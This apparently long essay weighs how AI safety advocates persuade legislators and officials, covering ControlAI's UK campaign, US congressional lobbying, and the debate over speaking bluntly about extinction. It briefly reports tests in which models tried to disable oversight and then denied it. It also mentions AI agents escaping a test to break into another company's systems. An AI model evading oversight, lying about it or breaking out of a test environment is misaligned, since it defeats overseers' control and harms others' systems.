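ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of people across the UK, which found that 79% supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. García Martínez says parliamentarians generally received the poll well, though some care more about polls than others. But a campaign group paid for it, and it is easy to tell a pollster that you support safety. The percentages also don't measure how many people would vote differently because of AI, which matters most to an MP worried about reelection.

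Newspaper articles were surprisingly popular. García Martínez usually brings a selection to meetings and says that, more often than not, the parliamentarian immediately asks, "Can I keep them?" An article in The Times or the Financial Times suggests that the public is paying attention, and it is easier than a campaign leaflet to show a colleague. However, keeping an article requires no commitment, so the request is weak evidence that the parliamentarian was convinced.

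Letters and visits from constituents show that somebody cares enough to make an effort. Researchers held ten conversations with current and former congressional staff to learn whether AI safety supporters should contact Congress. The staff generally agreed that contact can matter in the right circumstances, and that personal messages are far better than form letters, which may make up as much as 90% of the mail. Several described ways for junior aides to pass an especially moving message up to more senior people, outside the usual reports that count letters by subject. One staffer admitted that groups of constituents who come in person carry more weight, but hated to say that people had to fly across the country.

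The researchers favored this kind of campaigning, and found little that measured its effect on Congress directly. In one survey, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough for an undecided member to consider doing what the senders asked, but staff have an obvious reason to tell a surveyor that they listen to constituents. Better evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers randomly chose which state legislators would get emails from constituents. The emails made legislators 12% more likely to support a bill in Michigan and 20% more likely to support the key requests in New Hampshire. Members of Congress represent many more people than state legislators and get far more mail, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

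ControlAI has an online tool that helps people email their MPs, and García Martínez credits it with making the issue more prominent in Parliament. If the emails are nearly identical, American staff would probably discount them. This is a problem for advocates, because the messages that count most are the hardest to produce in large numbers.

Voters who worry about AI may also want something different than advocates do. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said in September 2026 that AI was one of the top issues, possibly the top one, when he talked to voters at home. But Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes lawmakers concentrating on what chatbots might do to children, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi that his party should campaign on data centers, the industry's political money, and protecting workers and kids. Advocates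 can use these concerns to get a meeting about AI, but then they have to explain how the concerns relate to extinction.

### Evidence people can see

The idea that an AI system might deceive its makers sounds less far-fetched once tests have shown one doing it. One of García Martínez's examples is a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such behavior. In its tests, models sometimes tried to disable their oversight, and some denied it afterwards. Apollo presented the main results in a video of under two minutes, and The Times reported that ChatGPT had tried to stop itself from being shut down. A parliamentarian can repeat that to a colleague without knowing how a neural network works.

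A skeptical staffer can reasonably object that the researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, and that misbehaving in a test is very different from killing someone. García Martínez claims only that such examples help people connect a clumsy chatbot with the danger the advocate is describing.

In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended a briefing on AI models whose safeguards no longer worked, and saw how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that members came away with new urgency about regulating AI. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" that so much was possible after a short time typing in questions. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was frightened that most of it was available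 off the shelf and said that "Congress is light years behind."

The demonstration needed little explanation because everyone in the room knew what a school shooting was. It also met Representative Ted Lieu's demand for a specific harm. But the danger the members saw was a person misusing AI. Pfluger concluded that Congress should work with the industry on guardrails to keep children safe, which is much less than an international halt. A demonstration like this could win advocates an ally on safety testing who still has no opinion about superintelligence. Both men spoke to reporters right after the briefing, when the impression was fresh.

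Comparisons with bridges, drugs and aircraft show a listener what safety rules for AI might look like. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load. Drug companies have to complete several phases of trials, and regulators have to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Legislative aides already know the agencies that enforce these rules. The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), he calls for an "FDA for AI," a reference to the Food and Drug Administration.

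The comparison weakens if a staffer asks what the test would be. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed way to show that a superintelligence is safe. A law requiring such proof might therefore amount to a ban. ControlAI wants a ban, but an office that thought it was supporting ordinary product testing might feel misled. A free-market office could also reply that drug regulators already keep useful medicines from patients for too long.

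### Coffee, suits and follow-up emails

People who work in Parliament spend much of their day listening to confident visitors who want something. García Martínez therefore thinks that sounding confident is easy and often makes people suspicious. It is better to say when a question is outside one's expertise, be open about how certain one is, and know one's own subject in detail. A staffer who has heard a visitor say "I don't know" has more reason to trust the visitor's next answer.

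García Martínez also asks parliamentarians about their own concerns and watches for when they take notes, which often means a point interested them. But García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps because the remark wasn't meant to be repeated.

An MP offered to fetch coffee before a short meeting that was already starting late. García Martínez looked at the long queue and declined, but a colleague ordered a black americano. The MP queued for about five minutes while García Martínez sat with the staffer and worried about the time. The colleague explained afterwards that visitors who can't spare five minutes for anything but their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and run, and García Martínez now accepts when offered coffee.

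Following up is less charming but probably matters more, because legislators get so much email that they may not answer a message simply because it came on a busy day. García Martínez has followed up "relentlessly" and says nobody has been angry and some people have thanked ControlAI for it. At PauseCon, one local organizer described contacting his representative's office for weeks until it came around. These accounts don't include the offices that found the emails annoying and never replied.

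García Martínez suggests that when two advocates attend a briefing, one can provide warmth and the other clarity. The MIRI employee at PauseCon instead divided the work by subject, which means that neither person has to bluff. In one meeting, the employee handled policy while a machine-learning engineer talked about AI. In the office of Representative Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, the employee explained the technology and De Simone handled policy. That may have been the employee's favorite meeting of the trip.

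A reader complained that García Martínez's first post didn't mention dress. The second post recommends a suit and a toothbrush, and describes a visitor whose meeting started late because security guards in Parliament found a can of chickpeas in his bag.

All of this is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it changes a legislator's mind. Rudeness can end a relationship with an office, but politeness is less of an advantage because company lobbyists are also polite, well dressed and persistent, and there are many more of them. García Martínez quotes Jason Green-Lowe's count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone in 2024. ControlAI differed from those lobbyists in its subject. Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that tech firms often came to talk about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks. They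 also liked the chance to ask "silly questions."

### Whether events did the persuading

AI changed much more than advocates' pitch did between 2023 and 2026, so legislators might have become worried without the advocates. García Martínez accepts part of this explanation for Britain. Deepfakes were a marginal issue in 2023 and became a serious political one, especially after new tools let people make and spread sexualized images on a large scale. The speed of AI development also made the subject feel immediate.

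A single product, Anthropic's model Mythos, had a noticeable effect in Congress. In spring 2026 the company limited it to selected customers because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. At the House roundtable that April, many members openly worried about this. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." According to the article, an advocate at the roundtable, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, warned instead that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns about AI.

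Staff also heard about the new models from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee's staff two separate classified briefings in April on what their models could do in cybersecurity. A committee aide described this to Axios as "proactive engagement." The companies selling the technology had already told the aides that it was dangerous, so the aides didn't need to hear it from a safety group.

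According to a commentary by LawAI, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed to support it and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had motivated her. The months of negotiation presumably mattered too.

The biggest reaction followed a September 8 post on X, in which Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Within three days, according to Solender, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings had drawn no comparable response. The timing also helped. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) notes that only weeks earlier, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped a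 test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI developer. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about that incident and planned an investigation.

Events still don't deserve all the credit. Coxon's resignation may have sped up the bipartisan Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, but can't have started it. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says the resignation largely motivated the bill, and attributes this to Semafor's sources. But the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), describes lawmakers "jolted awake" by the resignation and a bill that was already in the works. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported on July 30 that Klobuchar and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks right after the August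 recess. Rozen, writing for Reuters, also describes Thune discussing the bill in late July.

Interest in AI safety had been growing for some time before that. In October 2025, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* described rising concern on Capitol Hill and several new safety bills. In Britain, most of ControlAI's supporters had signed by February 2026, before Mythos, the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's post. Those events can't explain the signatures, though earlier ones might explain some of them.

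It is also hard to separate the effect of the events from the effect of the lobbying. Coxon's post persuaded people the same way the 2023 statement did, by telling them what the builders of AI believe. After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders went ahead with a private bipartisan briefing on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Senators newly alarmed by the news therefore went to hear two people who had been giving the same warning for years. Alarming news gives an office a reason to act, but the office also needs a proposal to support, and Lieu was by then promoting a bipartisan bill that would require AI developers to build in a kill switch.

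The companies had changed their position too, which made it easier for an office to act. On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices to urge action. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry." But Alex Bores, the New York legislator, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company really wanted to stop states from regulating.

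Still, Congress did little at first. Republican leaders gave Solender no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. A critic quoted in Common Dreams said the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months and was prioritizing a college sports bill. Mills (2026) writes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats were again demanding new restrictions in late November, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies.

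Some legislators found Coxon unpersuasive. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly because it would be "a waste" for the office's own staff to spend time learning about AI.

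## Whether to speak plainly about extinction

AI safety advocates have argued for years about whether that lawmaker is right that extreme predictions make the speaker less credible. Cautious advocates expect a staffer who hears that AI could kill everyone to dismiss the visitor as a crank and stop listening on every other subject too. Blunt ones expect staff to notice when a visitor is holding something back. Evidence about how legislators and aides react could in principle settle this, but the two camps mostly offer anecdotes from people who had already picked a side.

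### Caution in Washington

Wasil came to regret not stressing loss of control more in his 2023 meetings. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he distinguishes "high-directness advocacy," which means trying to tell people what you actually believe, from trying to tell them things that will go over well. He says the culture of Washington's AI safety community discouraged him and his peers from being direct, and that the strength of this effect surprised him. He thinks it slowed new policy work considerably.

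He grants that some people in Washington would lose influence, or "seriousness points," if they were fully direct, and that it is reasonable to fear that clumsy newcomers will damage what others have built. That fear is the best argument for caution, because a bad meeting can hurt people who weren't in it. An office that takes one visitor for a crank may not answer the next AI safety group's email. An advocate who has spent three years getting to know a committee's staff also has more to lose than someone in town for two months. The commenter who had tried AI policy work in 2018 agreed, and admitted to having been one of the many "socially-inept" people who cause problems there.

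But little testimony from staff supports the cautious side. Wasil mentions nobody in Congress who reacted badly to the word "extinction," and staffers often asked him to say more about it. He recalls that before GPT-4, many people in the field thought raising extinction with policymakers would make them look weird or crazy. He didn't know how true that had been, and few of the people he consulted were in a position to know. He also helped draft the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction and expected little from it, but later guessed that it mattered more than 100 times as much as many other things he did.

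### Soares's argument for bluntness

Nate Soares argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, and the comments on the post contain the main replies. He says that advocates who mostly fear superintelligence often talk to politicians about something else, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because they expect it to be better received. He considers this a serious mistake because it uses up the meeting and can alienate a politician who already worries about superintelligence and isn't interested in the other topic. An office that heard only about bioweapons this year may also lose patience when the same advocate returns next year to say that everyone is going to die.

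Soares also thinks listeners often notice something "fishy" when a person who believes AI will kill everyone asks only for companies to file annual reports. A staffer who senses a hidden motive may then guess the wrong one, such as helping the big AI companies.

Soares considers advocates courageous when they name the main problem as they see it, regardless of how forcefully they say it. An advocate can tell a senator that the senator doesn't have to agree, state the belief, offer to go through the reasons, and suggest working together wherever their interests overlap. "It would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons" fails this test when the speaker mostly fears superintelligence, but it would be fine from someone who mostly fears terrorists.

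He adds that listeners are good at noticing embarrassment. If an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the listener is more likely to treat the belief as shameful. So an advocate who once mumbled something about extinction and got a cool response can't tell whether the staffer disliked the idea or the way it was delivered.

Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner in late 2024, where an elected official was more worried about superintelligence than any of the guests had dared to sound. Soares says the guests told him afterwards that they were surprised, and that they have spoken more bluntly in later meetings, with what seemed to him like good effects. He isn't free to share all the details, and skeptics have suggested to him that officials like this one only say what they think their supporters want to hear. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research took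 the story as evidence about which beliefs go over well, but as little evidence about how to express them. The official had also reached this view before the dinner, so the guests' candor can't have produced it.

### Endorsements for a blunt book

Soares's newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked many people for endorsements before it came out, and he gives an unusually frank account of who said no.

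| People they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Very famous people, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole group said they didn't really endorse books, but many of them offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| About seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
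| People with a slight personal connection to the authors | Most gave a solid endorsement |

The national security result is impressive because members of Congress tend to take these people seriously. But there are only seven of them, and Soares doesn't explain how they were chosen. The table meant to track everyone who was asked "devolved into chaos," so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

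The elected officials are the most relevant group here, and their response fits the cautious view better. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public at the time. They may have agreed with it but thought saying so would hurt them.

Soares answers that the endorsements would be surprising even if he had deliberately picked the best ones. This is a good reply to the claim that no respectable person will engage with the subject, because a few counterexamples refute it. The endorsements are weaker evidence about the average congressional office. Someone who reads a whole book has chosen to spend hours on the argument, while a staffer has half an hour and several other meetings that day. Soares was also promoting his book, and the post asks readers to preorder it to help it reach the bestseller lists.

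### A vetoed bill in California

Both sides also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement that AI companies file annual safety reports. That leaves out a requirement that developers of the largest models be able to shut them down. But he is right that the bill wasn't presented as a response to a looming threat of extinction. During the drafting, he had advised its authors to be much more explicit about that threat and to include rules strong enough to avert it.

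One of those authors, a friend of Soares, took the veto as proof that this advice was dead wrong, believing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares thought the mild message had failed. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the existing tech companies. To Soares, these remarks show that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry and missed the point about extinction. However, neither quotation mentions the California bill, and neither man had a vote on it.

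Shlegeris asked which opponents of the bill would have supported it if it had been stronger. He didn't think the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it would have. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed a danger described by scientists and industry leaders, with rules proportionate to it, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public debate, although he admitted that this memory could be hindsight bias.

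If Soares remembers correctly, he and his friend partly wanted different things. Someone who wants a law passed this year has to count votes, and Soares had accepted that caution might work better for that. He cared more about what politicians would think the problem was the next time it came up. He believes SB 1047 did harm by implying that annual reports could pretty well solve the problem. Shlegeris believes that the bill, despite its limits, would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

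Soares acknowledges that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed. A single veto can't show what the governor would have done with a different bill. In 2025, the friend told Soares that the book endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. But the friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter, because what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

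### Plain claims and obvious claims

Shlegeris agrees that people should state their concerns plainly when someone asks about AI doom, but he objects to treating a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. A listener may already accept the claim, already reject it, accept it as soon as it comes up, have no opinion, or have heard it before and be unsure. He thinks a speaker should talk differently in each case. Otherwise the listener may not feel free to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?", and a staffer in that position will probably just nod.

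He has made this mistake himself. A blogger once criticized him for acting as if weird beliefs were obvious in a talk where he had hoped the audience would push back.

Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend a claim was obvious. An advocate could probably satisfy both men by saying something like, "I think AI could kill everyone, many people disagree, and I'd like to explain why I believe it." One commenter noticed that in Soares's good examples the speaker gives only their own view, while in his bad examples the speaker presses the listener to agree, with phrases like "we can all agree." A staffer can listen to a visitor's opinion without having to accept or reject it on the spot.

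Another commenter thought advocates could be too blunt or too guarded. At one extreme, an advocate tells lawmakers about nanobots turning the universe into paperclips. At the other, the advocate compares AI with vaccines and asks for more regulation, but avoids saying how AI could hurt anyone because the answer might sound like science fiction. The commenter guessed that most advocates were far too close to the second extreme, but admitted they didn't know what would have helped SB 1047.

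The two men still disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris attributed it almost entirely to improvements in AI, while Soares gave some of the credit to advocates who had been blunt from the start. If Shlegeris is right, a frank pitch should be better received now than in 2023, whoever makes it.

### The word "extinction" in the British Parliament

ControlAI came closest to testing this question. In September 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to support a short campaign statement. The first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The rest says that specialized AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security," and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate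 the most powerful systems.

García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they all said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed them. But ControlAI kept the word because leading experts describe the risk that way.

The staffers and MPs were wrong. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the statement. Writing for ControlAI in March 2026, Andrea (2026) put the figure at about one in two and said the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words." lgonza and a co-author, who studied the campaign, counted 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and calculated a conversion rate of 48.5%.

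The 48.5% rate covers only politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support the campaign. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if all of them counted toward the rate, they would account for only about 80 signatures, so around 45 of the 125 supporters must have signed by email or before their briefing. The word "extinction" didn't put these supporters off, even though nobody from ControlAI had met them to explain it first.

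This is the clearest case on record of staff misjudging how legislators would react to blunt language. Advocates who soften their message often do so on staff advice, so the mistake should make them more skeptical of it. But it was one mistake, and García Martínez doesn't say how many staffers and MPs made it. García Martínez advises asking whether feedback comes from two people, five or twenty, and demanding much more of it before giving up a core message than before changing a minor one.

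The statement is also less blunt than it looks. It attributes the claim about extinction to experts, so a signatory only has to agree that experts have said AI could kill everyone. An MP who doubts the claim could sign in good conscience. "I believe that AI could cause human extinction" would have been harder to sign.

Signing a statement also commits a legislator to little. According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 expert statement, was the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a public statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. His signature appears to have been sincere, but it didn't commit him to any particular law, as his later demand for a specific harm showed.

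Nobody knows how a softer statement would have done. It might have won more signatures, or it might have seemed too dull to bother with. ControlAI could have tested this by showing a random half of the parliamentarians a version that said "catastrophe" instead of "extinction." But with 80 people in each group and about half of them signing, only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more would have clearly stood out from chance.

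The early signatures helped attract later ones. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to get because they took the greatest risk. Support then grew steadily from about 10 people to between 40 and 50, then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. Someone who signed in 2026 was responding to dozens of familiar names as well as to the argument. This may explain much of the rise in the conversion rate, though ControlAI's pitch had also improved and AI was in the news more often.

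### Whether 125 signatures is a lot

The 93 Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 7% of MPs had signed. To judge whether that was good for a small group, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Two of these, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign and Greenpeace, recruited no parliamentarians and instead collected pledges from local councillors and voters respectively. The table compares ControlAI with the other six, using rates calculated from the study's totals.

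| Campaign and aim | Parliamentarians | Time | Per year | Per year for each full-time parliamentary worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, regulation of powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge, an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
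| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network, Conservative support for green principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, international development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI was fast, even though it started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few members knew much about. The People's Pledge, by contrast, was campaigning for a referendum that 61% of the public already supported.

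The finer rankings depend on uncertain numbers. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, so it may have done better or worse per worker than ControlAI. The study also counts ControlAI's campaign from December 2024, but García Martínez says it began asking for support that September. Counting from September makes the campaign 20 months long and lowers its rate to 75 a year, behind the People's Pledge.

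The authors rate signing ControlAI's statement as a high commitment and signing an early day motion, the formal but rarely debated type of motion that the Big Ask used, as a low one. Both consist of adding a name to a text. An MP in 2025 may well have felt more exposed signing the statement about extinction, but the authors judged this rather than measured it.

They have a stake in the result, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The authors declare all this and admit that signatures are not the same as policy, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Their comparison doesn't show whether the word "extinction" helped, since a fast campaign might have been even faster without it.

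### What the signatures led to

Some supporters did more than sign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. Although ControlAI's campaign had insisted on the word "extinction," the amendment uses more ordinary security language. It describes the emergency in terms of damaged infrastructure, weakened national security and severe harm to human life, and it treats superintelligence as a threat to national security.

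In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. This request was more demanding than the original statement because it named a particular bill, which the government opposed. As one would expect, fewer people signed, but the number was still substantial.

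The government did not change its mind. One signatory, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, also asked what ministers were discussing with other countries about the dangers of "superintelligent" AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions "serious risks" and international cooperation but does not use the word "superintelligent". It says existing regulators will continue to oversee most AI systems in the UK at the point of use.

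### Fewer public supporters in Washington

ControlAI's American results are harder to judge. According to lgonza, by May 2026 it had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in a similar period. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British supporters and more than 30 Canadian ones, but gives no American number.

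That doesn't mean American offices disliked the message. Most of the meetings were with staffers, who can't sign anything for their bosses. ControlAI also asks for more in Washington than it did at first in London. It says it wants a global prohibition on superintelligence and doesn't support measures that fail to deal with extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers. ControlAI speaks bluntly about the danger and makes a very ambitious request in the same meeting, so if an office says no, it is hard to know which one it objected to.

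Members of Congress have become more outspoken since 2025, when Soares complained that none would endorse his book. According to Rep. Dave Min's office, Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, predicted at the House roundtable in April 2026 that Congress would fail to set sensible limits and that in ten years "the house is on fire."

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also create a new federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders saw this as an issue for the midterm campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he says in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

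A blunt message is harder to put into a law than into a speech, because a law must define what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. An office could share Sanders's fear and still be unwilling to defend the bill's wording.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has come closest to giving Soares the public endorsement he wanted. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from Sherman's office, says that the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sums up the risk and that he developed the bill in consultation with Soares. The page compares the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to our ancestors' meeting with the Neanderthals, noting that "it didn't work out well for Neanderthals." It also dwells on AI becoming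 self-aware, which García Martínez says scheming does not require.

The bill is mild. It would fund research and set up a program at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to find ways to detect and prevent AI systems that form their own goals. Sherman's office talks of spending "a few million" dollars and says that a pause in AI research is unlikely. Soares had called it almost fishy to warn of extinction and then ask for annual reports, and a research program is not a much stronger request. But he had also advised working with politicians wherever interests overlap, and Sherman was at least willing to repeat the book's title.

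## Officials in government departments

If Sherman's bill became law, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to build the program it describes. Officials can't introduce bills or sign campaign statements, and they work within laws, budgets and priorities that other people set. But they draft much of what a president or minister announces, and they often decide what a vague promise about AI testing means in practice.

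### How an argument reaches an official

Officials often read the case for AI safety, while congressional aides usually hear it in a short meeting. A department preparing a policy may publish a request for information, known in Britain as a consultation or call for evidence, and invite anyone to reply in writing. Wasil's long policy paper was one such reply.

Dean Ball was a Trump appointee in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In 2025 he read many of the replies to the request for comments on the plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving, he says there were a little over 10,000 replies, many of them helpful and a few far more useful than the rest. He singles out specific, practical comments about electricity for data centers, which taught him the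 subject. Groups representing dairy farmers also raised points he would never have thought of, but he was not sure about enough farming proposals to give agriculture its own section.

Ball says the White House chief of staff can't look much further ahead than ten days, and that people who join the staff need to bring "fully baked" ideas. Ball had done most of his research for the plan before he started the job. An advocate might therefore achieve more by persuading someone who will enter government next year than by emailing someone already there.

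The plan has more than 90 recommendations. Ball looked for steps that agencies could take under their existing legal powers and budgets, which rules out much of what AI safety advocates want. Congress would have to pass a law to create a licensing system for frontier AI, but the government can improve security at the data centers its agencies use.

Other departments then have to approve the wording. Ball sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, partly to keep a grumpy official with 30 years in government from commenting on the whole plan. A member of Congress can introduce a bill that colleagues dislike, but a proposal inside government needs approval from officials who never met the advocate and may not know why a phrase was included.

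Officials also have to follow their political bosses' changes of priority. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called this part of a significant change in the government's approach. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. An advocate who returned to either institute that summer to talk about "AI safety" would have been using a term that political leaders had recently removed from the institute's name.

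### Career civil servants

Career civil servants have said very little in public about AI safety advocates. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, says he tends not to interview people in policy jobs because they usually can't tell him the interesting things they know. Career staff have an extra reason to be discreet, since they may have to work for the other party after the next election.

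The fullest account comes from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who attended the first day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he praises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for making the case about existential risk eloquently and powerfully, but he was not persuaded. Martin calls himself a "securo-pragmatist," meaning someone who sees AI as a useful technology with several separate and manageable dangers.

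His main worry is wasted effort. A decade or two ago, governments warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor." Martin thinks they did so in good faith but were wrong, and that the warnings drew attention away from flaws in ordinary software that allowed data theft on an industrial scale. "Hype hurts security," he writes. Representative Foushee made a similar complaint about AI, but Martin can cite a case from his own field in which he thinks the distraction happened. The comparison holds only if an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as the cyber catastrophe turned out to be, which Russell disputes. Martin does accept that somebody should monitor existential risk.

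In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism, to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that those ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but he also understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST was known for methodical measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the following month.

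The story relies on at least two anonymous sources who had "direct knowledge" of the situation and may not have worked at NIST, so nobody outside can tell whether three people objected or thirty. The staff were also reacting to a future colleague, and a scientist who is happy to hear out a lobbyist for half an hour may still not want that lobbyist running the tests. (Some agencies already had fellows whose salaries came from effective altruist donors.)

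No career official has published an account of a meeting with an AI safety advocate, so it is unknown whether the word "extinction" is received better or worse in a department than in a legislator's office, or whether anyone read the long consultation responses in full. Officials who spend years on biological weapons or cybersecurity might be much harder to impress than a legislative assistant, but they might also need less persuading that disasters happen.

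### White House advisers

People who worked directly for a president have been more forthcoming. Tantum Collins was assistant director for technology strategy at OSTP in 2021 and 2022, under President Biden. *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published just before he returned to the White House. Collins stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He had reason to be tactful because he was about to start another government job and many of the podcast's listeners are effective altruists. Open Philanthropy is also one of 80,000 Hours' biggest donors.

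Collins said that officials were paying more attention to AI risks of every kind, and that some of the advocates' concerns overlapped with work the government already did. Many people in national security had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before they worried about AI. Their work could reduce the same risks, even though they would not describe it as an effective altruist would or rank dangers by importance and neglectedness.

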